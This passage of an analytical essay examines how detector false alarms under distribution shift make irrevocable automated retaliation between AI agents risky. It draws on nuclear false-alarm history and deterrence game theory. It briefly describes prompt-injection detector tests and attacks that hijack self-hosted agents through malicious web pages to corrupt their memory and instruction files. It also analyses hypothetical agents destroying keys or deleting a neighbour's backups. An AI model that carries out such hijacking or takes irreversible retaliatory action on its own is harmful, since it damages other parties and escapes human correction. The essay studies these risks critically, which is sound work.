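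Adjusting the threshold would not have solved the problem. DeBERTa gave about a third of the difficult harmless prompts a score of at least 0.9. With F1 kept at 0.95 or more, the lowest achievable false positive rate on the public prompts averaged 23%. Temperature scaling halved the detector's calibration error on familiar data but changed no decisions at a threshold of 50%.

Harmless changes of format increased false alarms further. Shire and Kim took some of the difficult harmless prompts and wrapped them in JSON, a standard data format, surrounded them with other text or put an official-looking instruction in front. DeBERTa flagged 81% of the altered prompts, compared with 38% of the difficult prompts in their original form. One publicly available detector flagged all of the altered prompts. The added instruction might have made some prompts look more suspicious to a person as well, and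 Shire and Kim did not have people check the altered versions independently.

### AI agents that change their own files

Other detectors watch the programs on a computer. An AI agent that runs on its user's machine keeps files of memories, instructions and settings, and changes some of them as it works. An attacker who takes over the agent's decisions, for instance through a malicious web page, can use the agent's legitimate permissions to corrupt those files. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, tested general-purpose security tools against such attacks while agents did coding, office work, system operations and general assistance.

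A false alarm here is an alarm about a legitimate change, meaning one that no attacker caused. The broad detectors flagged a substantial part of the agents' legitimate activity, while the more selective ones covered only some kinds of attack. Adjusting detectors to the type of work an agent was doing helped only modestly.

Chen and colleagues identify a problem separate from the distribution shift between older software and AI agents. It would remain even if the detectors had been trained on plenty of agent activity. Suppose an agent adds a line to its memory file. The line may be a useful note or an instruction planted by an attacker, but either way the same program adds the same number of bytes to the same file. A detector that has only those facts must treat both alike, though one that could read the line would have more information. A's detector would have the same difficulty with B's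 copying of stored backups.

### When shift causes false alarms and when it causes misses

These results from new conditions show how widely the two error rates can diverge:

| Detector | New conditions | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (Atif and Ali) | From Canberra to the Canadian network | 87% | 78% |
| XGBoost (Atif and Ali) | From Canberra to the Canadian network | 87% | 27% |
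| XGBoost (Atif and Ali) | From the Canadian network to Canberra | 4% | 3% |
| Decision tree (Hakim and colleagues) | From the training network to Gotham | 57% | 56% |
| LightGBM (Bouke and colleagues) | Same network, new attacks | 8% | 0.02% |
| DistilBERT (Shire and Kim) | Legal text | 99% | 25% |
| DistilBERT (Shire and Kim) | Computer code | 44% | 3% |

The false positive rate depends only on how a detector scores harmless examples. If the detector, its threshold and the harmless behaviour stay the same, new attacks can lower the detection rate but cannot raise the false positive rate. This is why Atif and Ali's simulated evasion did not change the number of false positives, and it probably explains most of what happened on Friday in Bouke and colleagues' test.

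When harmless behaviour does change, it can fall on either side of the detector's boundary, as in the logistic example, so false alarms are possible but not inevitable. XGBoost raised many false alarms when moved in one direction and few when moved in the other. DistilBERT made opposite kinds of error on two subjects, although its false positive rate on legal text varied widely between training runs. A simpler detector that Shire and Kim could inspect had learned to associate words such as "directives" and "guidelines" with attacks. It also flagged 25% of the harmless legal texts, which came from European Court of Human Rights cases, but none of the harmless medical ones. Official language may therefore have caused some of these alarms, though Shire and Kim did not test that explanation.

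Performance on familiar data was a poor predictor of these results. XGBoost and RoBERTa performed almost equally in Canberra. The four industrial detectors had F1 scores within 0.001 of each other on familiar data, but on Gotham the worst flagged harmless traffic at more than 1.5 times the rate of the best.

For A, the closest comparisons are probably the tests in which harmless behaviour changed, because nearly everything B does is harmless and most changes in its behaviour will be of this kind. The size of the effect is harder to infer. Moving to another organisation's network is a bigger change than replacing a few routers, so a detector trained on B's own traffic should do better than 27%, at least at first. A detector that a vendor trained elsewhere might not.

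It is also unclear how well these figures apply to a detector built on a current language model. RoBERTa, DeBERTa and DistilBERT are much smaller, and RoBERTa was given only connection statistics. None of these experiments had a model judge whether another AI agent meant harm. A's developers would have to run that test themselves, using harmless behaviour from sources not used in training, and record both error rates.

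## What does a misfire cost when retaliation cannot be revoked?

The closest historical cases to A's problem come from nuclear warning systems. In 1960, 1983 and 1995, harmless events that nobody had prepared those systems or their crews for looked like the start of a nuclear attack.

### The moon, the sun and a research rocket

In the late 1950s the US Air Force began building the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a radar network for detecting Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. The Air Force required the network to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified military study. But nobody had considered the problem the moon would cause, as Wright explains in *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015).

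The first station, at Thule in Greenland, began operating around 1 October 1960. On 5 October the rising moon reflected its signals, and NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, received a level-five alarm, then the highest. Thule had two fan-shaped beams, one above the other. The moon entered the lower beam and reached the upper one 20 minutes later, whereas a missile's entire flight from the Soviet Union would have taken an estimated 33 to 46 minutes. The system predicted no points of impact, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, reports that the US bomber command did the same. Thule still lacked the tracking radar meant to reduce false alarms because the Air Force had postponed it to save money.

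Wright reports that the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9% certainty. Neither official history's account of the alarm gives this figure, so it is not established. The official histories describe a calm response, while Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes "a frantic flap" with bombers poised on runways.

The Soviet Union's first warning satellites, called Oko, watched the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space. Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that this view also made natural phenomena less likely to look like launches. But shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up in a way that maximised the sunlight reflected from high clouds. The system reported one missile launch and then four more.

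The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a warning with the system's highest reliability rating, and readings from other satellites matched it, according to an account by the London policy institute Chatham House. He had no confirming radar data, and bad weather prevented a visual check. He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds at 50/50. The system was new and had a poor record, and the top rating made him more suspicious because he didn't think it could be that reliable in those conditions. He also reasoned that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles".

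That last reason would not have applied if the sunlight had made the system report a much larger attack. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles by mistake if the system had reported hundreds of launches. But Petrov may not have been the only safeguard. Chatham House notes that Soviet policy was probably to retaliate only once under attack, not on a warning alone, and that the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically.

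In the third case, the radar detected a real rocket, a large one that Norwegian and American scientists launched on 25 January 1995 to study the northern lights. It climbed to nearly 930 miles and flew away from Russia, but to Russian radar crews it looked like a US Trident missile sent to blind their radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice never reached the crews. For the first time, President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase, which connected him to his military advisers. The crews then worked out that the rocket was heading out to sea. Forden is also fairly confident that Russia's satellites, which were watching the American missile fields continuously, showed no mass attack.

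Engineers designed the detection rules in 1960 and 1983, and in 1995 people misread a correct measurement. None of these systems was a learned classifier, so we can't use the cases to estimate a learned detector's false positive rate. But they show that a detector can report an attack with great confidence when it meets a harmless condition its designers left out. No response followed because people had information that the alarm didn't contain and a few minutes to use it, and A's trigger allows for neither.

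People don't always prevent the response, and we can't tell from these cases how often they would. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner and killed all 269 people aboard. Chatham House recounts that the airliner had strayed into Soviet airspace because of an autopilot error, and that ground controllers had confused it on radar with an American surveillance plane. The fighter pilot reported flashing lights, but he was still ordered to fire. This was an error of human judgement, and it is the closest case here to an actual misfire because a harmless action set off a response that nobody could undo.

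### Perimeter

Soviet leaders also worried about the opposite error, failing to retaliate because an American strike had killed them or cut their communications before they could give the order. They built Perimeter largely for that reason. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) describes it as a system for a "semi-automatic" strike under specified conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. If the conditions were met, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would send launch orders to missiles in their silos.

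Unlike A's trigger, Perimeter's conditions included both nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. A detector that predicts an attack can register the moon as missiles, but the moon wouldn't meet either condition. Requiring both should rule out many false alarms, although an accident or a smaller war might still have satisfied them. The officers were a further check, but it is unclear how much of one, because Russia has not declassified the system's history. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that the system combined so much automation with so few people.

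American officials relied more openly on people. In 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter to expect more false alerts and to keep trusting "the human element" of the warning system. The political scientist Scott Sagan thought this too optimistic, because officers might have reacted differently if a false alert had coincided with a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

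### How many retaliations would be mistaken?

Suppose A's detector judges whole sessions of traffic instead of single records, and call each session an encounter. Of 10,000 encounters, 10 are hostile and 9,990 are harmless. With a detection rate of 95%, the detector produces an average of 9.5 true alarms. The number of false alarms depends on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | False alarms in 10,000 encounters | Share of alarms that are false | Chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless encounters |
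|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 51% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 91% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 500 | 98% | 99.4% |

An ordinary detector would raise all these alarms, but A retaliates at the first one. If hostile and harmless encounters arrive in random order, the first alarm is as likely to be false as any other. Even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, A's only retaliation is slightly more likely than not to be a misfire. That retaliation would come after about 500 encounters on average, or after about 20 if the false positive rate were 5%.

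Even if the classifier caught every attack, 98% of its alarms would still be false. Successful deterrence raises that share. If A's threat prevented nine of the ten attacks, 91% of alarms would be false even at the 0.1% rate.

The last column is calculated separately. If f is the false positive rate, the detector classifies one harmless encounter correctly with probability 1 − f, and n of them in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When f is 5% and n is 100, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

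Misfire rates can be well above 5% after a shift. Atif and Ali measured 27% for XGBoost on the Canadian network, and at that rate A would have only a 4% chance of getting through ten harmless encounters without a misfire. A's rate might be lower, since B's network would probably change less than in that test, but A would still need a very low rate to avoid a misfire over many encounters.

### Why shift makes errors cluster

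The formula 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a false alarm in one encounter doesn't change the chance of one in the next. Distribution shift breaks this assumption because one change affects many encounters. If B replaces its routers, the detector may flag every backup from then on if the new backups look hostile, or none if they look harmless. Similarly, the moonrise that set off the alarm at Thule would probably have set it off again without a correction.

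Suppose that in nine out of ten periods of 100 harmless encounters, conditions are familiar and the false positive rate is 0.1%. In the tenth period, conditions have shifted and the rate is 49%. The average rate is then about 5%, for which the formula gives a 99.4% chance of a false alarm in any one period. The true chance is much lower:

0.9 × 9.5% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 19%

Clustering makes a false alarm less likely in any one period, because most false alarms fall in a few bad periods and A retaliates only once. But A's developers would not have known the 5% average. If they had tested the detector only in familiar conditions, they would have used a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and estimated the risk at 9.5%, half its true value. Over ten periods, their estimate would be 63% and the true risk 87%, if shifts occur independently in each period.

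Clustering also means that a good record gives little reassurance. A thousand encounters without a false alarm are evidence that the rate is low under the conditions in which they occurred, but only weak evidence of what it will be once B changes its routers.

Agreement between detectors can mislead for the same reason. If two detectors each flag one harmless encounter in a thousand and their errors are independent, both will flag the same harmless encounter only once in a million. If the same unfamiliar behaviour triggers both, that could happen as often as once in a thousand. In 1983, readings from the other Oko satellites matched the false warning, but this agreement added much less evidence than it seemed to.

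### When is retaliation worth the risk?

Whether A should act on an alarm depends on what each outcome is worth. Let p be the probability that B's action was hostile. Let V be the benefit of answering a real attack and C the cost of a mistaken response, both measured against doing nothing:

| | B's action was hostile | B's action was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A retaliates | V | −C |
| A does nothing | 0 | 0 |

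Retaliating is worth pV − (1 − p)C on average. This is more than zero only when

p > C / (V + C)

If a misfire does as much harm as a correct response does good, A should retaliate when p exceeds 50%. If the harm is 99 times as large as the good, the threshold rises to 99%.

The rule needs a positive V, but in the original break-in example V is −10, because cutting the link only adds to A's losses. The benefit of deterring B comes before any attack, so it belongs in the decision to make the commitment, not in V. For V to be positive, the response itself has to achieve something, such as preventing more theft. Suppose B would take another 15 from A if it got away with one break-in. Cutting the link would then save A 15 but lose it 10, so V is 5. A misfire loses A 10 and saves nothing, so C is 10 and the threshold is 10/15, or 67%. If A also counts the 10 that an innocent B loses, C is 20 and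 the threshold is 80%.

No alarm in the earlier table meets even the lower threshold. At false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, an alarm has a 49%, 9% and 2% chance of being real, respectively. A detector with graded scores could do better by selecting only the strongest alarms, but p must be the probability of hostility in present conditions, and a score calibrated before a shift may no longer measure that.

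If A could restore the link after a mistake, a mistaken cut lasting a day might lose it 0.1 in traffic, a hundredth of the loss from an irrevocable cut. V is still 5, because A can leave the link down if the attack proves to be real. The threshold falls from 67% to 0.1/5.1, or about 2%, so A could reasonably act on an alarm with a 9% chance of being real.

The US military had both kinds of response. Wainstein and colleagues point out that bombers could take off on an ambiguous warning and turn back later, but missiles could not be recalled. The rule gives a much lower threshold for sending up bombers than for launching missiles. A US doctrine for regional missile warning makes a similar trade-off, accepting possible false warnings in return for more time to alert people (Nautilus Institute, 2026). This makes sense when a false warning mostly leads to an unnecessary trip to a shelter, but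 it would be a poor model for an irrevocable trigger.

### The value of waiting

The rule compares retaliating now with never retaliating. Often A can also wait for better evidence. Suppose waiting an hour would settle whether B's action was hostile, but would let an attacker take a further L = 1 from A. If the attack is real, A then retaliates and gains V − L = 4. If it isn't, A loses nothing.

Take an alarm with a 49% chance of being real:

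| Choice | Average result for A |
|---|---|
| Retaliate now | 0.49 × 5 − 0.51 × 10 ≈ −2.7 |
| Ignore the alarm | 0 |
| Wait an hour, then decide | 0.49 × 4 ≈ 2 |

If A can't wait, its best choice is to ignore the alarm. Waiting is worth about 2 more than ignoring it. The option to wait also raises the confidence A needs to retaliate immediately from 67% to 91%, because retaliating now beats waiting only when p exceeds C/(C + L), which here is 10/11.

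Even inconclusive evidence can help A decide. Suppose a separate check confirms 90% of real attacks but also mistakes 10% of harmless actions for attacks. If it confirms the alarm, the probability of an attack rises from 49% to about 90%; otherwise it falls to about 10%. A should then retaliate only if the check confirms the alarm. This calculation assumes that the check's errors are independent of the detector's, so a second detector trained on the same data would be less useful than an independent check with the same error rates.

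Waiting of this kind may have mattered a great deal in November 1979. The National Security Archive quotes an account by Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary. In it, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at night reporting that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles. The president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Brzezinski asked for confirmation and heard in a second call that the number was 2,200. One minute before he meant to wake the president, he learned in a third call that the other warning systems showed no launches. Software that simulated an attack had reached the live displays, so the cause was a computer error rather than distribution shift. NORAD officers later said they had thought almost from the start that the warning was probably false.

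When retaliation cannot be revoked, evidence can help A only if it arrives before the trigger fires. An hour after A's detector fires, B may prove that the suspicious traffic was only its archives moving to a new provider. A will then know that it made a mistake, but it can't restore the link because the keys no longer exist.

Waiting has a downside, and if L is large, acting quickly can be right. In the early 1960s, American bombers had to take off before Soviet missiles arrived, so the radar network's 15 minutes of warning were critical. Wainstein and colleagues write that planners expected missiles in submarines and silos to depend less on a quick reaction because they could survive an attack. Likewise, A could reduce L by keeping copies of its important files where B can't reach them. It would then lose less while it checked an alarm, and would have less reason to adopt a trigger that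 fires at once.

### Learning from a false alarm

False alarms at Thule led to improvements. After the moonrise alarm, engineers kept the moon's reflections from reaching the computer. New alarms then came from electrical interference, which Ray traces to vehicles near the radar reflectors and to maintenance equipment. The operators put suppression kits on the vehicles and confined the equipment to screened rooms. Satellites and their fragments then caused false alarms until another modification in July 1961. These corrections took about nine months and depended on false alarms that did no harm.

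If the first alarm had started an irrevocable response, nobody would have had the chance to find the others. A's response is irrevocable, so it has the same problem. Suppose four kinds of harmless behaviour on B's network would each cause a false alarm. If A could restore the link, it could lose 0.1 each time, label the behaviour harmless and retrain the detector, for a total loss of 0.4. If A can't restore the link, it loses 10 on the first kind and never discovers the other three. It also stops receiving traffic from B, so it has no new examples to learn from.

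Other agents might benefit from A's mistake if the developers discover it and correct other copies of the detector in time. But copies share the same errors, so if many agents use the detector and a software update changes all their neighbours' traffic in one night, they could all misfire before anyone corrects it. No source documents such an event, but it follows from the fact that one shift can affect many encounters.

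Even when a mistake can be reversed, learning from it makes the same error less likely but gives little protection against new ones. After the 1979 incident, the US Defense Department built a separate facility to keep training software from entering the live system again. Seven months later, a faulty computer chip caused another false warning, with displays showing two missiles, then none, then 200. Forden concludes that such accidents are inevitable because complex organisations keep failing in new ways.

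### How one misfire can set off another

Suppose B also has a detector and has committed to deleting A's stored backups if that detector reports an attack. A's detector misfires, so A cuts the link and destroys the keys. B did nothing hostile, so from B's side this is an unprovoked and harmful act. B's detector reports an attack, and B deletes the backups.

One initial error is enough for both sides to retaliate. A's act was harmful, so B's detector correctly flagged it, and a more accurate detector would only make B's retaliation more certain.

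Mutual retaliation is much more likely when each detector can respond to the other side's retaliation. Suppose both detectors have a false positive rate of 0.1%, each judges 100 harmless encounters, and errors are independent. Each detector then has a 9.5% chance of misfiring at least once. If neither responded to the other side's retaliation, both sides would retaliate only if both detectors misfired, which has a probability of about 0.9%. But the chance that at least one misfires is 18%. If the other side detects the resulting retaliation 95% of the time and responds, the chance that both retaliate is about 17%.

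The prospect of a counter-response also raises A's threshold. Suppose the backups are worth 5 to A, so A loses an average of 0.95 × 5, or 4.75, from B's response. A's loss from a misfire then rises from 10 to 14.75. The benefit of answering a real attack falls from 5 to 0.25, because B's detector will probably react to the cut even if B started the conflict. Together, these changes raise the threshold from 67% to 98%.

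A chain can also start with a precaution. After a suspicious but inconclusive alarm, A might move its backups away from B's network and change its encryption keys. These steps are harmless, but they create a lot of sudden, unfamiliar traffic, so B's detector could misfire as it would on a data migration. A would then face a real attack triggered by its own precaution.

During the Cold War, officials and journalists worried that a false alert on one side could set off an alert on the other. In the false alert of November 1979, at least ten American fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane. In June 1980, bomber crews started their engines. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect such an alert on their own warning systems and begin a "chain reaction", and an official would not promise that it couldn't happen. The National Security Archive found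 no clear evidence that Soviet intelligence had noticed the 1979 alert before the press reported it, though the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter afterwards. A chain reaction was plausible, but neither incident is known to have started one.

A misfire can also make later alarms more believable. Chatham House argues that the distrust of 1983, which the destruction of the Korean airliner had deepened, made Petrov's warning more credible than it would have been at other times. Suppose a neighbour's misfire convinces A's developers that 1% of encounters are now hostile instead of 0.1%. With a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, they will calculate a 91% chance that an alarm is real. If B is in fact no more hostile than before, the true chance is still 49%. At a threshold of 67%, the developers would now consider retaliation justified even though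 the true chance is below the threshold.

The chain can stop if one side can pause. When A's developers discover their mistake, they can explain it to B. If B can revoke its commitment, it can check the explanation and keep the backups, which limits the damage to the link. If B's commitment is irrevocable too, the backups may be gone before the explanation arrives.

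## Do false alarms weaken deterrence, and is commitment still worth having?

A accepts the risk of a misfire in the hope that its threat will keep B from attacking. But false alarms also weaken that threat, because the more often A retaliates against harmless behaviour, the less B gains by not attacking.

### The deterrence condition

Let g be B's gain from an attack, L its loss if A retaliates, t the detection rate and f the false positive rate. B expects g − tL if it attacks and −fL if it behaves, so the threat deters B when

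g < L(t − f)

In the original break-in example, B gains 3 and stands to lose 10, so t has to exceed f by more than 0.3.

A ten-point drop in the detection rate weakens deterrence as much as a ten-point rise in the false positive rate. The table shows the gain below which the threat deters B when L is 100. The first three rows assume a detection rate of 95%, and the others use rates that researchers measured in new conditions. None of the detectors they tested backed a threat, so the last column is an inference.

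| Detector | t | f | L(t − f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 95% | 0.1% | 94.9 |
| Assumed | 95% | 5% | 90 |
| Assumed | 95% | 78% | 17 |
| XGBoost on the Canadian network | 87% | 27% | 60 |
| RoBERTa on the Canadian network | 87% | 78% | 9 |
| LightGBM facing new attacks | 8% | 0.02% | 8 |
| XGBoost without time-to-live, on the Canadian network | 3% | 38% | −35 |

At a false positive rate of 78%, B will probably lose the link whether or not it attacks, so any gain above 17 makes an attack worthwhile. LightGBM, which misses nearly all the new attacks, deters about as little as RoBERTa, which flags most traffic of either kind. With the detector in the last row, B would face retaliation 38% of the time for harmless behaviour and 3% of the time for an attack, so attacking would be the safer choice even if it brought B nothing.

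These figures cover a single encounter, but A's commitment covers all of them. Suppose there are 100 encounters and that a cut costs B the same L whenever it comes. If B always behaves, the link survives with probability (1 − f)¹⁰⁰. If B attacks in the first encounter and behaves afterwards, the link survives with probability (1 − t)(1 − f)⁹⁹. Multiplying the difference by L gives the new limit on the gains that A can deter:

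L(t − f)(1 − f)⁹⁹

| False positive rate | Limit over one encounter | Limit over 100 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94.9 | 86 |
| 1% | 94 | 35 |
| 5% | 90 | 0.6 |

A false positive rate of 5% barely weakens the threat in one encounter. Over 100 encounters, though, B is almost certain to lose the link through a misfire even if it never attacks, so the threat no longer deters it.

Strictly, t and f in these formulas are B's estimates of A's error rates. If B hasn't noticed that A's detector has become unreliable, it will keep behaving, and A may misfire anyway. A could try to influence B's estimates by advertising its detector, but B can't check A's claims. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) analysed a similar game in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*. In their game, a defender sends unverifiable signals about its ability to retaliate. The signals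 deter the attacker in some equilibria, but in another the defender profits by luring the attacker into attacking more.

### A threat can work and still cost too much

In the break-in example, A ends with 7 if it makes no threat and B breaks in. If the threat deters B, A ends with 10, unless a misfire destroys the link and leaves A with nothing. A therefore gains from the commitment only if the chance of a misfire is below 30%.

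Across 100 harmless encounters with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of a misfire is 9.5%. A's expected payoff is about 9, so the commitment is worth having. At a rate of 1%, the chance of a misfire is 63% and A's expected payoff falls to 3.7. The threat still deters B, because B would gain only 3 from the break-in and the threat can deter gains of up to 3.5. But A would do better to tolerate the break-in. Commitment stops being worthwhile for A when the false positive rate rises above about 0.36%.

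A would accept more risk if attacks were more harmful. If A lost 6 instead of 3 from the same break-in, the commitment would be worth having whenever the chance of a misfire was below 60%. A's developers can make this comparison only for the conditions in which they measured f. If they committed A when the rate was 0.1% and it then rose to XGBoost's 27%, A would almost certainly misfire and end up worse off than if it had tolerated the break-in.

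### Several possible attackers

So far B has been the only suspect. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender with several potential attackers. At most one gets an opportunity to attack, and it chooses whether to take it. The defender then receives a signal, which includes everything it knows about a possible attack, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

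An attacker gains x from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender loses K if someone attacks it. Retaliating gives the defender y if the target is guilty and y − 1 if the target is innocent, where y is less than 1, so the defender retaliates when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − y. Each attacker knows its own x and the defender knows its own y, but each knows only the distribution of the others' values.

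The defender can make three kinds of error, and Baliga and colleagues give a real case of each. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to enter its voter database. It was a false alarm: the hackers were working for the Michigan Democratic Party and simulating a Russian intrusion. Iran failed to detect the Stuxnet worm for over a year while it damaged centrifuges at Natanz, and blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage. In 1998 the US Defense Department misidentified an attacker when it attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq. It sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

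In the more general deterrence condition used here, the attacker holds back if x is below a sum with one term for each possible signal. Each term is the probability of the signal if the attacker attacks minus its probability if nobody does, with the difference multiplied by the chance that the defender retaliates after the signal. If there is only one kind of alarm and the defender always retaliates after it, the sum is t − f.

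One attacker's aggression also emboldens the others. Suppose B and a third network, C, are equally likely to attack A, and the alarms can't distinguish between them. Ignoring false alarms, each causes half the alarms. If C starts attacking three times as often, B's share drops to a quarter. A defender that retaliates only when it is at least 40% sure of guilt will then stop retaliating against B, so B can attack more freely. Committing in advance partly prevents this. If A's trigger ignores C, then C's attacks no longer shield B from retaliation, but A may punish B for attacks that C made.

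In this model, reducing false alarms never weakens deterrence and can strengthen it. Each alarm becomes better evidence of guilt, so the defender retaliates more readily, and an attack adds more to the attacker's chance of facing retaliation.

Other improvements can backfire. In one of Baliga and colleagues' examples, the defender learns to recognise a conclusive clue that appears in a quarter of attacks. An ordinary alarm without the clue then becomes less convincing, so the defender is more reluctant to retaliate after one, and the probability of attack rises from 25% to 33%. A defender that could commit in advance to retaliating after ordinary alarms would avoid this.

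### Which signals should trigger retaliation?

Baliga and colleagues prove that commitment makes every attacker less likely to attack, or at least no more likely. The defender has to retaliate more after some signals, but it may do best by retaliating less after others. They illustrate this with a single attacker and three signals:

| Signal | Probability if attacked | Probability if not | Retaliation without commitment | Retaliation with commitment |
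|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0% | 0% |
| Ambiguous | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% | 0% |
| Strong | 1/2 | 1/6 | 50% | 75% |

The ambiguous signal is equally likely whether or not there was an attack (t = f), so retaliating after it deters nobody. Without commitment, the defender retaliates after it anyway whenever its benefit from punishing a guilty party, y, is high, because attacks are so common that the chance of guilt is still 50%.

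The best commitment makes retaliation more selective. Without the commitment, an attacker faces retaliation 42% of the time and a party that doesn't attack faces it 25% of the time, a difference of 17 percentage points. With the commitment, the figures are 37.5% and 12.5%, a difference of 25 points. The defender deters more attacks and halves the risk of retaliating against a party that doesn't attack.

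This result supports firm commitment, but it is also a reason not to make threats harsher across the board. Baliga and colleagues discuss a proposal to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack launched from their territory. A threat that broad would apply even when the evidence was weak, such as the location of a server. As it deterred more attacks, a larger share of the remaining alarms would be false.

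To choose which signals should trigger retaliation, the defender has to know how likely each one is after an attack and after harmless behaviour. Baliga and colleagues assume the defender knows this, but after a distribution shift it no longer does. Suppose harmless behaviour changes so that, when there is no attack, the strong signal appears half the time instead of a sixth of the time. A defender that kept its old rule would retaliate against attackers and innocent parties equally often, 37.5% of the time, so its threat would deter nobody.

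### Permanent punishment in a noisy world

Economists met a similar problem when studying cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to produce less so that prices stay high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price falls both when someone cheats and when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the price falls below it, they compete normally for a fixed period and then return to the agreement.

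Nobody cheats in the resulting equilibrium, but price wars still break out when demand is weak. The firms have to punish low prices even though they know nobody cheated, because otherwise cheating would be profitable. If the punishment were permanent, a bad enough slump would eventually end the cartel.

A's permanent cut has the same weakness. Suppose the link is worth 1 a day to B, and the detector judges one encounter a day with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Even if B never attacks, a false positive will trigger the permanent cut after about 100 days on average. With a five-day suspension instead, B would lose a little under 5 each time. That would deter attacks worth up to about 4.5 to B, including a break-in worth 3, and the link would be up about 95% of the time.

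Short suspensions can't deter break-ins that offer B a large gain. If a break-in were worth 90 to B, only a permanent or nearly permanent cut would deter it. No cut could deter a break-in worth more than 94, because B can't expect more than about 100 days of use from a link that false alarms will eventually end.

Later work on the cartel model gives an argument for severe punishment. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, showed that some of the best equilibria use only two production levels. In a passage quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), Pearce explains that a milder punishment with a wider trigger generally wastes more, because it is worse at distinguishing good behaviour from bad. It is usually better to punish severely, but only after the signals that most clearly indicate bad behaviour.

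The deterrence condition shows why. Suppose A wants to deter gains of up to 30. A wide trigger with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate requires a penalty L of 33, and a harmless B loses an average of 1.7 per encounter. A narrow trigger with rates of 60% and 0.1% requires a harsher penalty of 50, but a harmless B loses an average of only 0.05.

So A has a good reason to combine a severe penalty with a high trigger threshold, provided the highest scores are the strongest evidence of provocation. In the logistic example they weren't, because B's archive migration scored higher than the known attack.

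### When each side misreads the other

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, analyse a game in which the defender makes no commitment and decides how to respond after each alarm. The defender always notices an attack but sometimes mistakes peaceful behaviour for one. The probability of that mistake is a false positive rate.

If the attacker never attacked, the defender would know that every alarm was false and ignore it, so the attacker would gain by attacking. But if the attacker always attacked, the defender would always retaliate, and the attacker would do better not to attack. In equilibrium, each side therefore chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

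Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that a higher false positive rate leads to more attacks and more retaliation. For example, suppose the attacker gets 2 from an unpunished attack, 1 from peace, 0 from an attack that meets retaliation and −1 from retaliation when it hasn't attacked. Suppose also that the defender retaliates if the probability of an attack is at least 50%. If the false positive rate rises from 1% to 27%, the probability of an attack rises from about 1% to 21%, and the probability of retaliation after an alarm rises from 51% to 68%.

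A commitment to retaliate after every alarm would deter the attacker at either false-alarm rate. But at the 27% rate, a peaceful neighbour would suffer mistaken retaliation in 27% of encounters, compared with about 18% without the commitment.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky also study repeated encounters between two parties that both prefer peace, but each suspects the other of being a type that always attacks. Suppose A misreads B's first peaceful act as hostile and turns hostile itself. B doesn't know about the misreading, so it takes A's hostility as evidence of bad intentions and turns hostile too. B's response then seems to confirm A's suspicion. If the parties are suspicious enough, one misreading can trap them in conflict permanently.

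This trap disappears if both sides can see how each act was perceived. B would then recognise A's hostility as a mistake and could keep acting peacefully until A read B's actions correctly. In the model, two peaceful parties always recover this way. But recovery takes repeated chances to show good intentions, and B has no such chances after an irrevocable cut.

Making errors rarer doesn't always solve the problem either. In another version of the model, each side remembers only the other's latest act. When misreadings become rarer, conflicts start less often but last longer, because each side is more convinced that an apparent attack is real. As a result, the share of time spent in conflict does not approach zero even as the error rate does.

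There is still a case for an automatic trigger. Acemoglu and Wolitzky discuss "tripwires", strict limits that a defender enforces to stop an opponent from taking a little more each time. Tripwires can work when extreme signals are very informative and both sides are patient and can see the signal. If only the defender can see it, the defender will be tempted to let violations pass, because it expects its opponent to behave and will attribute a bad signal to chance. The threat then loses its force. An automatic trigger removes that temptation, although B still can't see what A's detector reported.

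### Do automated threats persuade people?

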